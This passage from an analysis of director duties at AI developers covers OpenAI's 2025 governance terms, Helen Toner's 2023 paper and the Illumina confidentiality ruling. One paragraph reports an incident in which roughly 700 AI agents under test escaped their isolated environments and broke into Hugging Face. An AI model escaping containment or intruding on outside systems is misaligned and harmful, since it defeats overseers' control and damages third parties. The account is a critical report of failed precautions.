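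They also argue that directors recruited for their background should not simply represent the group they come from. A student trustee with a full vote, for example, must use it to serve the university's purposes. By the same reasoning, Christiano does not sit on OpenAI's board as the delegate of AI safety researchers. If many of them wanted a particular model stopped and he thought stopping it would make things worse, he would have a duty to vote against them. This conflict should arise less often for him than for student trustees, because safety is much closer to OpenAI's stated purpose than low tuition fees are to a university's.

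### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI reorganised, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wanted this purpose to survive the creation of a company with ordinary investors. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* pointed out that the previous for-profit's operating agreement had put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance the two.

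The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, restored part of the old priority. It requires the PBC's charter to make directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The memorandum also records that the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries".

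Under the other important term, the SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk by measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, but a contract is supposed to give it an effective right of approval over what the PBC does on safety and security. Its chair may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and committees, and receives all the safety information that the company's directors receive.

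The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists broadly the same commitments. The California memorandum adds that the PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It also requires members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC to be available four times a year. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute about the memorandum.

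Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training meant to make clear that they serve the mission and no private interest. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give this training together. This arrangement is slightly odd, because an employee of the company helps teach the charity's directors how to remain independent of it.

None of these terms mentions what directors may say in public, but they give members of the SSC a stronger remedy than a newspaper article, because the committee can stop a release without persuading the public that it should be stopped. This is a good reason to expect less public criticism from Kolter and Christiano than from an academic with no vote. The reason is weaker if the rest of the committee disagrees with them, or if the danger comes from something other than a release.

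The rule about interests may also help a director of the PBC. Suppose the company has found a dangerous flaw and its directors are deciding whether to tell customers now or after a share sale. If that is a safety issue, the rule bars them from considering the share sale, so a director who argued for immediate disclosure could not properly be accused of forgetting the shareholders. The rule's reach is uncertain because OpenAI has not publicly described what it counts as "safety and security", as the campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) observed in a review of the agreement's first year.

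### Critics' assessment after a year

That review, published in September 2026, rated 20 of OpenAI's commitments. Not For Private Gain judged that OpenAI had kept five, presumed that it had kept eight more, and called it potentially noncompliant on three. On the other four, it was undecided or gave OpenAI partial credit. One of the three potentially broken commitments was the rule that only the mission counts on safety questions. The other two concerned the staff and resources the PBC must provide to the nonprofit, and whether most of the PBC's directors are really independent.

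Its main evidence about safety was an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

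The incident shows that OpenAI's precautions failed badly. It is weaker evidence that anyone broke the rule about the mission, because that rule restricts the reasons for a decision and does not guarantee good results. Engineers who kept a test running because they misread the logs made a mistake, but they did not put investors first. Not For Private Gain acknowledged how little is public and left open whether the SSC had heard about the earlier escapes. The people who know the reasons are mostly those who took part in the discussions, and a director who described them publicly would be revealing board deliberations, one of the riskier kinds of statement to make.

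In May 2026 Kolter testified about the SSC in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This counts against the campaigner Robert Weissman's claim, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped something dangerous or only asked for a little more testing.

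Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a less reassuring answer at the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, he described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". It would be unfair to read that answer as a full account of the nonprofit's role, but Not For Private Gain took it as a sign that OpenAI's leaders think of the nonprofit mainly as a source of grants. It had also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the company.

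In October 2026 another group of critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum on nonprofit control but not the intent. Both groups have campaigned for tighter control of OpenAI, so they are not neutral. But their central complaint, that outsiders cannot see what the nonprofit does with its powers, is hard to dispute.

### May a mission-bound director warn the public?

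The case for a public warning starts with the people a charity serves. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". In Michael's case, Noble accepted that a dissenting company director could take his concerns to fellow shareholders. One could argue by analogy that a dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation may take her concerns to the public.

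The comparison is limited because shareholders elect a company's directors and so can act on what they hear, while the public has no vote on the Foundation's board. Charity law gives beneficiaries no right to govern, and courts routinely dismiss students' attempts to force universities to sell particular investments, according to Aprill and Horwitz. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, so the closest equivalent to Michael's speech to the shareholders would be a letter to the attorney general.

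A director does not need this comparison to justify expressing general views or criticism based on public facts. The mission is justification enough, provided the director reasonably believes that speaking will serve it. When Christiano joined the board, he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director of an ordinary company might struggle to explain how such a remark served its shareholders, but warning that AI might harm humanity is close to the centre of a director's job at a charity whose purpose is that AI should benefit humanity.

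The mission is a less reliable defence when the warning contains secrets. Amsel may think that revealing the February test, in which Tarn's model wrote working code for a cyberattack, would protect the public. Her fellow directors may think the details would mainly help attackers. Both sides are appealing to the mission, so her commitment to it cannot settle the matter. She would need to explain why public disclosure was better than a vote or a report to an authority, which could protect people without publishing the method.

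A mission-bound director who knew that the company was about to endanger a great many people, and did nothing, would surely have failed in the duty to the mission. This gives some support to the stronger claim that such a director must warn the public, and that silence is itself a breach. But a director can do a good deal without speaking publicly, such as voting to halt the release, pressing the SSC to act and reporting the danger to the attorney general.

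The Restatement's wording also leaves the choice of means to the director's reasonable judgement. If the duty always required publicity, a director who lost a vote on safety would have to go public or be in breach, and few boards could then discuss anything frankly. The claim that the duty requires going public is most plausible in a narrow case, where the board has refused to act, the authorities have been told and done nothing, the danger is imminent, and people could protect themselves if they knew. Even then, a director's silence would probably be a clearer moral failure than a legal one.

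### Toner and OpenAI's lawyer

The two ideas of a director's duty came into conflict in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Toner later said that a company lawyer had told the board that its decision might cause OpenAI to collapse, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that she replied that the company's destruction might be consistent with the mission, and that she described the lawyer's warning as an intimidation tactic.

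Toner's reply was a fairly ordinary statement of charity law, though many people found it outrageous. The Restatement's commentary, as quoted by Nonprofit Law Blog, says that "the best interests of a charity may not be in its perpetuation". Sometimes a charity serves its purposes better by dissolving and giving its assets to another charity with similar aims. If the lawyer's argument was simply that a director must keep the organisation alive, it rested on the wrong standard for a nonprofit board.

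OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that the PBC must still use, also supports her. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is safety-conscious and comes close to building AGI first. An organisation that has made this promise cannot treat its own success as its whole purpose. OpenAI's mission is an outcome for humanity, which does not depend on OpenAI building AGI itself. The Manhattan hospital's purpose, by contrast, included treating patients in a hospital.

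Still, the lawyer may have had a better argument than the one Toner reported. The Restatement describes an orderly dissolution, with the assets going to a similar charity. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff might have gone to Microsoft, where Altman was threatening to rebuild the company, and OpenAI's nonprofit would have had no authority over them. A director could reasonably have thought that this would leave the technology under the control of people with no duty to the mission. Toner's principle was right, but it is much harder to say whether OpenAI's collapse that week would have served humanity.

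The exchange is also a limited guide to public criticism, because the lawyer was objecting to a board decision, not to an article or an interview. Toner's paper on ChatGPT's release raises the issue more directly. Even when she defended the board's decision to the press afterwards, she declined to discuss exactly what had led to it.

### When the majority decides what the mission needs

A nonprofit's mission did not protect the ACLU's dissidents or Todd Zywicki at Dartmouth. At the ACLU, both sides could appeal to the mission. Opponents of the committee's proposal could object that a free speech organisation was betraying its purpose by silencing its own directors, and the committee could answer that an organisation with less money defends fewer people.

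Dartmouth's trustees could similarly have believed Zywicki's attack on the college harmed its work, while he believed the college needed the criticism. A director's duty to the mission does not give them the final say on what it requires. The majority of the board usually decides, and it can often decline to re-elect a colleague who disagrees. A director who thinks the majority has abandoned the mission, rather than just misjudged what it requires, needs somebody outside the board with the authority to intervene.

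### Complaints to an attorney general

The attorney general usually oversees nonprofits. California's has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, and this extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets there, according to the California Department of Justice's memorandum with OpenAI. Even informal action may influence a nonprofit, since the ACLU's committee withdrew its proposal after an informal warning from New York's attorney general.

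Anyone can complain, and many people have complained about OpenAI. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian civic groups, has repeatedly asked Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that in May 2026 the coalition complained about a contract with the chip company Cerebras. The contract was worth $20 billion, and Altman and D'Angelo, both OpenAI directors, personally held shares in Cerebras, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. A director's complaint would carry more weight than the coalition's, because a director would know whether Altman and D'Angelo had left the room for the vote.

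Attorneys general often lack the resources to pursue every complaint, and they tend to concentrate on self-dealing because it is easier to identify and prove, as Aprill and Horwitz explain. A complaint about the Cerebras contract would allege self-dealing, but a director who reported that the board had become too relaxed about dangerous models would be asking them to judge AI safety, which few state lawyers are trained to do.

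OpenAI may be an exception, since both states have already spent a long time on it. Bonta's office has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Not For Private Gain quotes Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, as saying that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". California can also use its twice-yearly meetings with the nonprofit's directors to ask whether anyone on the board is worried. However, the directors who must be available belong to the Mission and Strategy Committee, and the memorandum does not require the SSC to take part.

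### Directors who sue their own board

California also lets a director of a nonprofit public benefit corporation sue, under section 5142 of its Corporations Code, to remedy a breach of charitable trust, which broadly means the misuse of assets that the charity holds for its purposes. An officer, the attorney general, or anyone the attorney general authorizes can also sue. A director who sues must notify the attorney general, who can then intervene.

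A hostile board can respond by getting rid of the director. The California Supreme Court considered this situation in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023). Debra Turner was a director and the president of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a charity in San Diego. She sued her fellow directors over how they had settled a claim by the founder's disinherited son. During the case, her term ended and the board did not re-elect her. Lower courts held that she had lost the right to continue the suit because she was no longer a director.

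The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that a director who has properly begun such a suit can continue it after losing the seat. Otherwise, the people accused of misusing a charity's assets could end the case by voting out the director who brought it, and the attorney general might not have the resources to take it over. The decision does not stop a board from treating a critic as Dartmouth treated Zywicki, but doing so no longer ends the critic's lawsuit.

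The ruling protects people who, like Turner, file suit while they are still directors. Someone who resigns in protest and then decides to sue would need some other basis for the suit. A director considering both should therefore take legal advice before resigning.

It is doubtful whether a director of the OpenAI Foundation could use section 5142. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, and its memorandum with California describes its directors' duties as arising under Delaware law. Delaware courts have been less willing to let directors sue. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the state's Supreme Court held that a director could not sue on a company's behalf solely in his capacity as a director, partly because the company's shareholders could already sue. A charity has no shareholders, so that reason is weaker for the Foundation, and a Delaware judge might treat it differently. Until one does,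 a Foundation director who believes that the board has abandoned the mission can rely more safely on the attorney general's power to sue than on his or her own.

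## Helen Toner's 2023 paper as a test case

In October 2023, two years after joining OpenAI's board, Helen Toner published the CSET paper *Decoding Intentions* with fellow technology and security researchers Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. A few paragraphs criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Altman objected, and the disagreement became a dispute about whether Toner should stay on the board. The case is useful because the paper is public and several people involved have since testified about it under oath.

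### What the paper argues

Most of the paper is about governments. A state may want to assure its rivals that it will use military AI cautiously, but a reckless state could give the same assurance. The paper's solution is the costly signal, which CSET defines as a statement or action that will bring the sender political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to keep its word.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner described four kinds of cost. A government or company can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink costs at the start, for example by building expensive testing facilities. Installment costs come later, as when a developer agrees to ongoing checks on its systems. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender may earn them back, as with money spent on making AI models easier to interpret. The last two categories come from the political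 scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

The paper applies these ideas to military AI, to governments' promises to respect human rights in their use of AI, and to companies that release large language models. OpenAI appears in the company case study, which compares two attempts to show a commitment to safety.

OpenAI's attempt was the GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's risks that it published at the model's release in March 2023. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers had received the card well, but that it had been less successful as a wider signal because OpenAI's other actions overshadowed it, mainly the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. They acknowledged that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous "research preview", and that its customers were already using the underlying model. But ChatGPT's popularity alarmed other companies,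 which tried to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. Google created a fast-track "green lane". The paper compared this to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It also mentioned complaints about copyright, the working conditions of people who label data, and how easily users could get past the models' safeguards.

Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similarly capable. According to the paper, Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". The paper classed the lost revenue as an installment cost.

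This is milder than it sounds in summary. The corner-cutting described in that sentence was mainly by OpenAI's competitors, in response to ChatGPT. Toner and her co-authors suggested that OpenAI had helped to start a race and that Anthropic had behaved better, which is a serious criticism for a director to sign. But they did not call ChatGPT dangerous or ask OpenAI to withdraw it.

### Altman's objection and Toner's defence

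The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner. He argued that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight, and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis of how hard it is for the public to understand what countries and companies intend to do with AI.

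Altman was right that criticism from a director carries weight, but that is true of any criticism a director could write. If it were enough to make the paper improper, directors could only praise OpenAI or keep quiet. It is a better reason to word criticism carefully than to avoid publishing it.

The FTC inquiry is a more specific concern, though it overlapped little with the paper. The agency was reportedly interested in false statements ChatGPT made about people and in how OpenAI handled personal data, whereas the paper was about competition between developers. An investigator could also have found the same events in the press. Still, OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to dislike the timing, since a company under investigation does not want to have to explain a director's criticism.

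Toner's description of the paper as academic fits its contents. CSET presented it as advice to policymakers and recommended that they practise using costly signals in planning exercises with allies and competitors. But this does not settle the dispute, because academic freedom does not release a director from her duties.

### What the witnesses said later

Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member when the paper was published, gave a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial) in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* in October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he calls the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He did not remember what the criticism was, but remembered that the paper praised Anthropic. He had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and had supported it at least once.

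Sutskever's evidence shows that Altman was not the only person who thought Toner had behaved badly. It is weaker evidence that she broke a rule, because when OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether the paper was "appropriate", he gave his opinion and did not cite any board policy or confidentiality agreement.

According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), Altman then falsely told another director that Tasha McCauley, an outside director, wanted Toner removed. In deposition extracts that Heath published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, McCauley agreed that this was one of the incidents behind the board's later decision to dismiss Altman.

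Toner's seat mattered more than usual. The board had six members, three of whom (Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman) were OpenAI executives. Without Toner, the executives would have outnumbered the outside directors by three to two. Toner testified that the board was also deadlocked over adding another AI safety expert, partly because of Altman. Heath reports that Paul Christiano was one of the candidates the board had considered. Altman's complaint may still have been sincere, since he could have been annoyed by the paper and also seen an opportunity in it.

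In November the board dismissed Altman, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats when he returned, as CBS News recounts. Some early coverage made the paper look like a main cause of the dismissal. Toner said in a podcast interview that the press had overplayed the paper's role, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Her testimony at the 2026 trial was consistent with this. She described a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor" rather than any one action, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

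Toner is probably right about the paper itself. The dispute it caused is harder to dismiss, because McCauley counted Altman's false report among the reasons for firing him. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it did not settle whether the paper was proper, because those claims concerned OpenAI's change from its original nonprofit form.

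### Did Toner use inside information?

Directors have a legal duty not to disclose or misuse what they learn in confidence, and Toner appears to have met it in this paper. The footnoted passage about ChatGPT describes a public release and its effects on other companies. Anthropic had already explained its delay in a public statement in March 2023.

"Decoding Intentions" says that OpenAI "presumably" saw no need for more detailed safety tests because ChatGPT's underlying model had already been in use. As a director, Toner could have asked the company for its reason. Either she did not know it or she chose to write as an outsider would, and in both cases she was not passing on a secret.

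She also left out a damaging fact that she knew. Robertson and colleagues report that she later testified she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Including this would have made the paper's criticism much stronger, because a company whose board did not know about a release can hardly have considered carefully what the release would signal. But publishing it in 2023 would have revealed how OpenAI dealt with its directors, and she could not then have defended the paper as resting on public facts.

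Toner's experience on the board may still have influenced which public facts she chose, just as Amsel's may have in the post about the two dates. But preventing that would mean forbidding directors to write about their industry at all.

### Did the paper serve a rival?

This is also a legal question under the duty of loyalty, but only if Toner was acting for Anthropic or had a stake in its success. Toner published a comparison that anyone could read, including everyone at OpenAI, whereas Simon Michael, the dissident director of Shocking Technologies, privately told an investor how to get better terms from the company.

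OpenAI's lawyer tried to suggest a closer connection to Anthropic. She asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and about its link to Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who works at Anthropic with her brother Dario, its chief executive. This chain of acquaintances does not show that Toner owned shares in Anthropic, took money from it or wrote the paper at its request, any of which would have made the accusation of disloyalty much more serious.

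OpenAI's board had also discussed what counted as an excessive conflict of interest. By Toner's account in Heath, the directors had settled on close involvement with a company training advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. Praising such a company in print does not amount to close involvement with it. Altman had argued for a stricter standard in April 2023, when he suggested that Adam D'Angelo should leave the board. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold access to other developers' models but did not train competing ones. Toner thought that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse. D'Angelo's business did at least give him a financial interest, though, and no one has shown that Toner had one.

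The comparison was riskier as a matter of good conduct. Sutskever remembered the praise but not the criticism, and other colleagues may well have read the paper the same way. Toner could have predicted that OpenAI's staff would object more to a director holding up their competitor as the better example than to an argument about races between AI companies.

Toner took a large personal risk in making the comparison, but it is one of the easier parts of the analysis to question. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Dario Amodei had repeated his claim that Anthropic held Claude back to avoid an arms race and lost its market lead as a result. Even if that is true, most outsiders could not see the sacrifice at the time. A company may also delay a product because it is not ready, and the delay may do little to slow a race if competitors have heard what the product can do.

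### Did it help the mission?

The legal question is whether Toner sincerely and reasonably believed that publishing would serve OpenAI's mission. She could meet that standard fairly easily. A race in which companies skip their safety reviews would obviously threaten the mission, and policymakers who can tell a serious commitment from an empty one are better able to prevent such a race.

Whether publishing was wise is a separate question about good conduct. The short case study probably changed few policymakers' minds, and most of the paper's advice did not depend on it. But it annoyed colleagues whose cooperation Toner needed and gave Altman a reason to seek her removal. If he had succeeded, the mission would have lost one of its few outside votes on the board.

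This argument has a limit, because a director who always avoids risking her seat will never use it to say anything unwelcome. Toner could also reasonably have expected a mild academic paper to attract little attention. Hardly anyone outside the field would have heard of it if the board had not dismissed Altman the next month.

### Should she have warned her fellow directors?

Delaware law appears to have no general rule requiring directors to show colleagues an article before publishing it. Unless the board has its own rule, advance notice is a matter of good conduct.

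It is not clear whether Toner warned anyone about the paper. Sutskever's reaction suggests that it surprised him, but he did not say so. If she gave no warning, that was probably her clearest mistake. Sending the relevant paragraphs a week before publication would have taken very little effort. OpenAI could have prepared an answer for the FTC or pointed out a factual error, and her colleagues would have been less likely to see the paper as an ambush.

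The case against giving the board advance notice is that it invites pressure. Altman was a director as well as the chief executive, so telling the board meant telling the person with the most reason to object. Telling only the chair would not have avoided this, because the chair, Brockman, was also OpenAI's president. Toner's co-authors, Imbrie and Daniels, owed OpenAI nothing, and they could also fairly have objected if a company they were writing about had been able to delay or soften their work.

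Toner could have met most of these concerns by giving the other directors notice of the paper without a right to approve it. She could have told them when it would appear and asked them to point out errors or confidential information, while making clear that the conclusions were the three authors' own. A colleague who had raised no objection then would have found it harder to call the paper obviously inappropriate later.

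Standards of good conduct applied to Altman too. He could have raised the paper at a board meeting and proposed a policy on directors' publications, which would have given Toner a chance to reply. On McCauley's evidence, he instead misrepresented one director's view to another, which was a worse breach of trust than publishing a paper without warning.

### The same paper in other circumstances

If Toner had kept the criticism of ChatGPT but removed the comparison with Anthropic, her legal position would hardly have changed, since the comparison was probably lawful. Her colleagues would have had much less reason to suspect her of favouring a competitor, though Altman's points about a director's influence and the FTC would have remained. The paper would have needed another example of a company making a sacrifice for safety, perhaps from an industry where OpenAI did not compete.

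Neither Imbrie nor Daniels was an OpenAI director, so if either had published the paper alone, OpenAI would have had no complaint about a director's conduct. Its staff could still have disputed the argument, as with any outside criticism. Daniels wrote about costly signals under his own name that December, in an article on US government policy that CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) summarises. But removing Toner's name from the paper would have helped only if she had stayed out of the work. If she had drafted the OpenAI passage and let a co-author take the credit, she would have hidden from readers that the criticism came from a director, which they needed to know. Secretly giving a co-author inside information would have been worse.

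On an ordinary company's board, Toner would have had to defend the paper by its effect on the company's long-term value. She might have argued that an accident anywhere in the industry would bring lawsuits and strict regulation. That argument is reasonable, but the paper praised Anthropic for giving up revenue, and shareholders would probably dislike reading that from their own director.

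## What a director must keep confidential

Helen Toner could defend her paper partly because it revealed nothing she had learned in the boardroom. Delaware judges call directors' access to company information "essentially unfettered", and it extends to advice from the company's lawyers, as Fioravanti explained in *Icahn Partners LP et al. v. Francis deSouza et al* (2024). Directors need this access because they are responsible for how the company is run. In return, they owe the company a duty of confidentiality, which forbids them to disclose or misuse non-public information they obtained as directors.

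Delaware lawyers generally treat confidentiality as part of the duty of loyalty, according to guidance on the legal publishing site JD Supra. A company shares its secrets with directors so that they can act for it. A director who uses those secrets for himself, or gives them to someone with different interests, puts another interest ahead of the company's. Simon Michael did this when he told Littelfuse that no other investor was likely to rescue Shocking Technologies.

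### Papers, votes, legal advice and trade secrets

Board papers are the documents that managers send to directors before a meeting. At Tarn, the invented AI developer, they might include a draft safety report, a cash forecast and a list of customers threatening to leave. Some of the facts in them will also be publicly available, and Ruth Amsel may repeat those.

Deliberations and votes can be sensitive even when the decision itself is public. Everyone knows that Tarn released its model on 3 March, but if it came out that the board had voted five to two, journalists and competitors would try to identify the two directors who voted against. If Amsel announced only that she had voted against the release, she would still reveal that the board was split and that most of her colleagues disagreed with her.

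Legal advice has extra protection because attorney-client privilege allows a client to keep its communications with its lawyers out of court. The company is the client, so one director cannot give up the privilege on her own. The privilege covers what the company and its lawyers said to each other, but not the underlying facts. Tarn could not make the results of its February test privileged by emailing them to a lawyer.

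Trade secrets are valuable because competitors do not have them. An AI developer's trade secrets include its training methods and its model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. A safety critic would rarely need to reveal any of this to make an argument.

A company cannot make information confidential just by calling it confidential. Fioravanti contrasted the case before him with *Kerbawy v. McDonnell* (2015), another dispute over shared company documents. The documents in *Kerbawy* were "fairly unremarkable", the board itself often gave shareholders material that it considered confidential, and nobody could convincingly identify any harm.

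### How board policies fill gaps in the law

Delaware's courts have not clearly defined what counts as confidential or how far the duty extends, according to JD Supra's guidance. Fioravanti quoted two lawyers who wrote in 2011 that the boundary between a permissible disclosure and a breach of duty was "far from clear".

The guidance recommends that boards settle some of these questions with a policy suited to their members rather than a standard form. For a board with an academic on it, a useful policy would say whether directors may reveal their own votes, whether they may explain a decision the company has already announced, and who can give permission. Without such a policy, a cautious director will probably say nothing on these subjects, and one who speaks more freely may get into trouble.

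A director who has agreed in writing to a policy of keeping all board material secret can hardly say later that she thought sharing it was allowed. This was one of the main problems for the director in the Illumina case.

### Icahn Partners v. deSouza

Illumina makes tools for reading genetic material. In September 2020 it agreed to pay $8 billion to buy back GRAIL, a former subsidiary that was developing a blood test for cancer. It completed the purchase in August 2021, although European Union rules required it to wait for regulators to finish their review. The European Commission later fined it €432 million. The Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Illumina to give GRAIL up.

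Funds controlled by the investor Carl Icahn bought shares in Illumina in February 2023. They held about 1.4% of the company and proposed three candidates for its board. In May the shareholders elected one of the candidates, Andrew Teno, who worked for another of Icahn's companies. About a week before the election, the funds had formally requested Illumina's records on its purchase of GRAIL. Illumina offered them certain documents if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but the funds did not reply.

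Teno soon gave them a way around this. When he joined the board, he agreed to Illumina's code of conduct, which barred him from sharing confidential information except as his duties required. He then received confidential papers and legal advice, some of it from before he joined, and passed material to Icahn and his companies. In October 2023 the funds used it to sue nine current and former directors for breach of duty. They filed the complaint under seal, so the public could not read the confidential information in it.

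Illumina asked the court to remove every passage that relied on what Teno had supplied. On 16 January 2024, Fioravanti agreed. He accepted that Teno was entitled to see the information, but not that he could give it to the funds. Earlier cases had allowed a director to share a company's secrets with a shareholder in two situations:

1. The shareholder put the director on the board, through a contractual right or its own voting power.
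2. The director also controls the shareholder or owes it fiduciary duties. Judges have reasoned that a person with "only one brain" cannot know something as a director and not know it as the manager of an investment fund.

Neither applied to Teno. The funds had nominated him, but with 1.4% of the shares they could not elect him by themselves. He was an employee of an Icahn company and did not run any of the funds that sued.

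Teno also argued that nobody had told him to keep the material from Icahn. He said he had mentioned to another director at a board dinner that he told Icahn "the important stuff", and that the director had not objected. Fioravanti was unconvinced, because Teno had agreed to the code of conduct and the online portal where he read the papers carried a notice that everything in it was confidential. Mondaq's commentary on the case, *Circle of confidentiality*, says the code was a significant factor in the decision.

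The funds' last argument was that a sealed complaint did no harm. Fioravanti answered that the purpose of removing the passages was to stop the funds from using information they had no right to, regardless of who else could read it. He quoted an earlier judge, who had said that people who have "someone else's stuff" have to give it back. In that earlier case, an anonymous whistleblower had sent documents to lawyers who were suing Wal-Mart. The lawyers had to return the documents even though the whistleblower may have acted in good faith.

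Fioravanti did not decide whether Illumina's directors had behaved badly over GRAIL, and he did not order Teno to pay anything. He also wrote that his ruling should not be read as banning disclosure of legal advice in all circumstances, and referred to the example of a director who learns of a possible crime and feels compelled to contact the police.

### What the Illumina ruling means for academics

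A safety researcher could easily make Teno's mistake. Teno gave information to people he worked with and whose aims he presumably shared. Amsel might similarly send Tarn's test results to a campaign group that owns a few shares, believing the group would use the results well. The law firm Duane Morris' *Circle of Trust* (2024) concludes that a director cannot act as an informant for allied shareholders unless one of the special relationships exists. It admits that this may seem counterintuitive, since a director appointed by one investor may share information with that investor, whereas one elected by a wider vote may not.

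The ruling also suggests that an academic's employer has no claim to board information. Carnegie Mellon employs Zico Kolter but did not put him on OpenAI's board, so its claim is weaker than that of the Icahn funds, which had nominated Teno. Kolter could not show a board paper to his department just because his colleagues worry about AI safety.

At OpenAI, by contrast, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the PBC, which looks like the first of the two permitted situations. So a director who sits on both boards can probably share what he learns at the company with the Foundation. But this permission covers only the Foundation. Fioravanti quoted two authors who warned that a shareholder with access to a director's information is not free to pass it on to anyone it likes.

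### After a director leaves

A director who leaves a board no longer has a duty to advance the organisation's interests, but generally still has a duty to protect the secrets learned there. If Amsel resigned from Tarn tomorrow, she could criticise its next model as harshly as any other professor, but still could not publish the February test or the names of the two directors who wanted to wait.

Some of these secrets matter less as they age. The information that Michael leaked about Shocking Technologies was out of date by April 2012, five months later, and a forecast for last year's sales may be worth little to a competitor. But a security weakness is worth hiding until someone fixes it, and legal advice usually stays privileged until the company gives up the privilege.

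A court can also require former directors to testify. Toner and Tasha McCauley gave evidence in *Musk v. Altman* about events on OpenAI's board, years after they had left it. A director who answers lawful questions under oath is much safer than one who volunteers the same account on a podcast, but the public may have to wait a long time for a lawsuit that requires such testimony.

### When the company's shares are publicly traded

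A stock market listing makes careless remarks more dangerous, because almost anyone who hears inside information can trade on it within seconds. US insider-trading law forbids people to trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty. It can also punish a director who passes on such information for a personal benefit, if the recipient trades on it. These rules can apply to unlisted companies too.

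Investors who learn a board's confidential information from a director may also lose their freedom to trade. Fioravanti thought most activist investors would prefer not to receive it for that reason. An academic director should be equally careful about what they tell friends and students who own shares.

Listed companies must also follow Regulation FD (fair disclosure), a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. If a company, or a director or senior executive speaking for it, gives important information to investors or market professionals, the company must also give it to the public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate, and promptly if it was accidental. Suppose Tarn is listed and Amsel tells fund managers at a dinner that its next model will be three months late. If she was speaking for Tarn, it has to announce the delay. If she leaked the information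 in breach of her duty, the rule does not treat her as speaking for Tarn, but she has broken confidentiality and may face insider-trading liability.

These rules may soon matter to AI developers. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and OpenAI may list in 2027. The listed company would presumably be OpenAI Group PBC, where Kolter and Paul Christiano are only board observers. Regulation FD might therefore apply to them less directly than to the company's directors, but insider-trading law could still cover them because they hear the company's secrets in confidence.

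Expressing general views on AI policy would remain lawful after a listing, though a director's lawyers may worry more about it. If Amsel writes that no developer is ready for the next generation of models, some investors will sell Tarn's shares. However, a listed company must publish regular accounts and describe the main risks to its business, which gives a director more public facts to use in criticising it.

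### The case for secrecy

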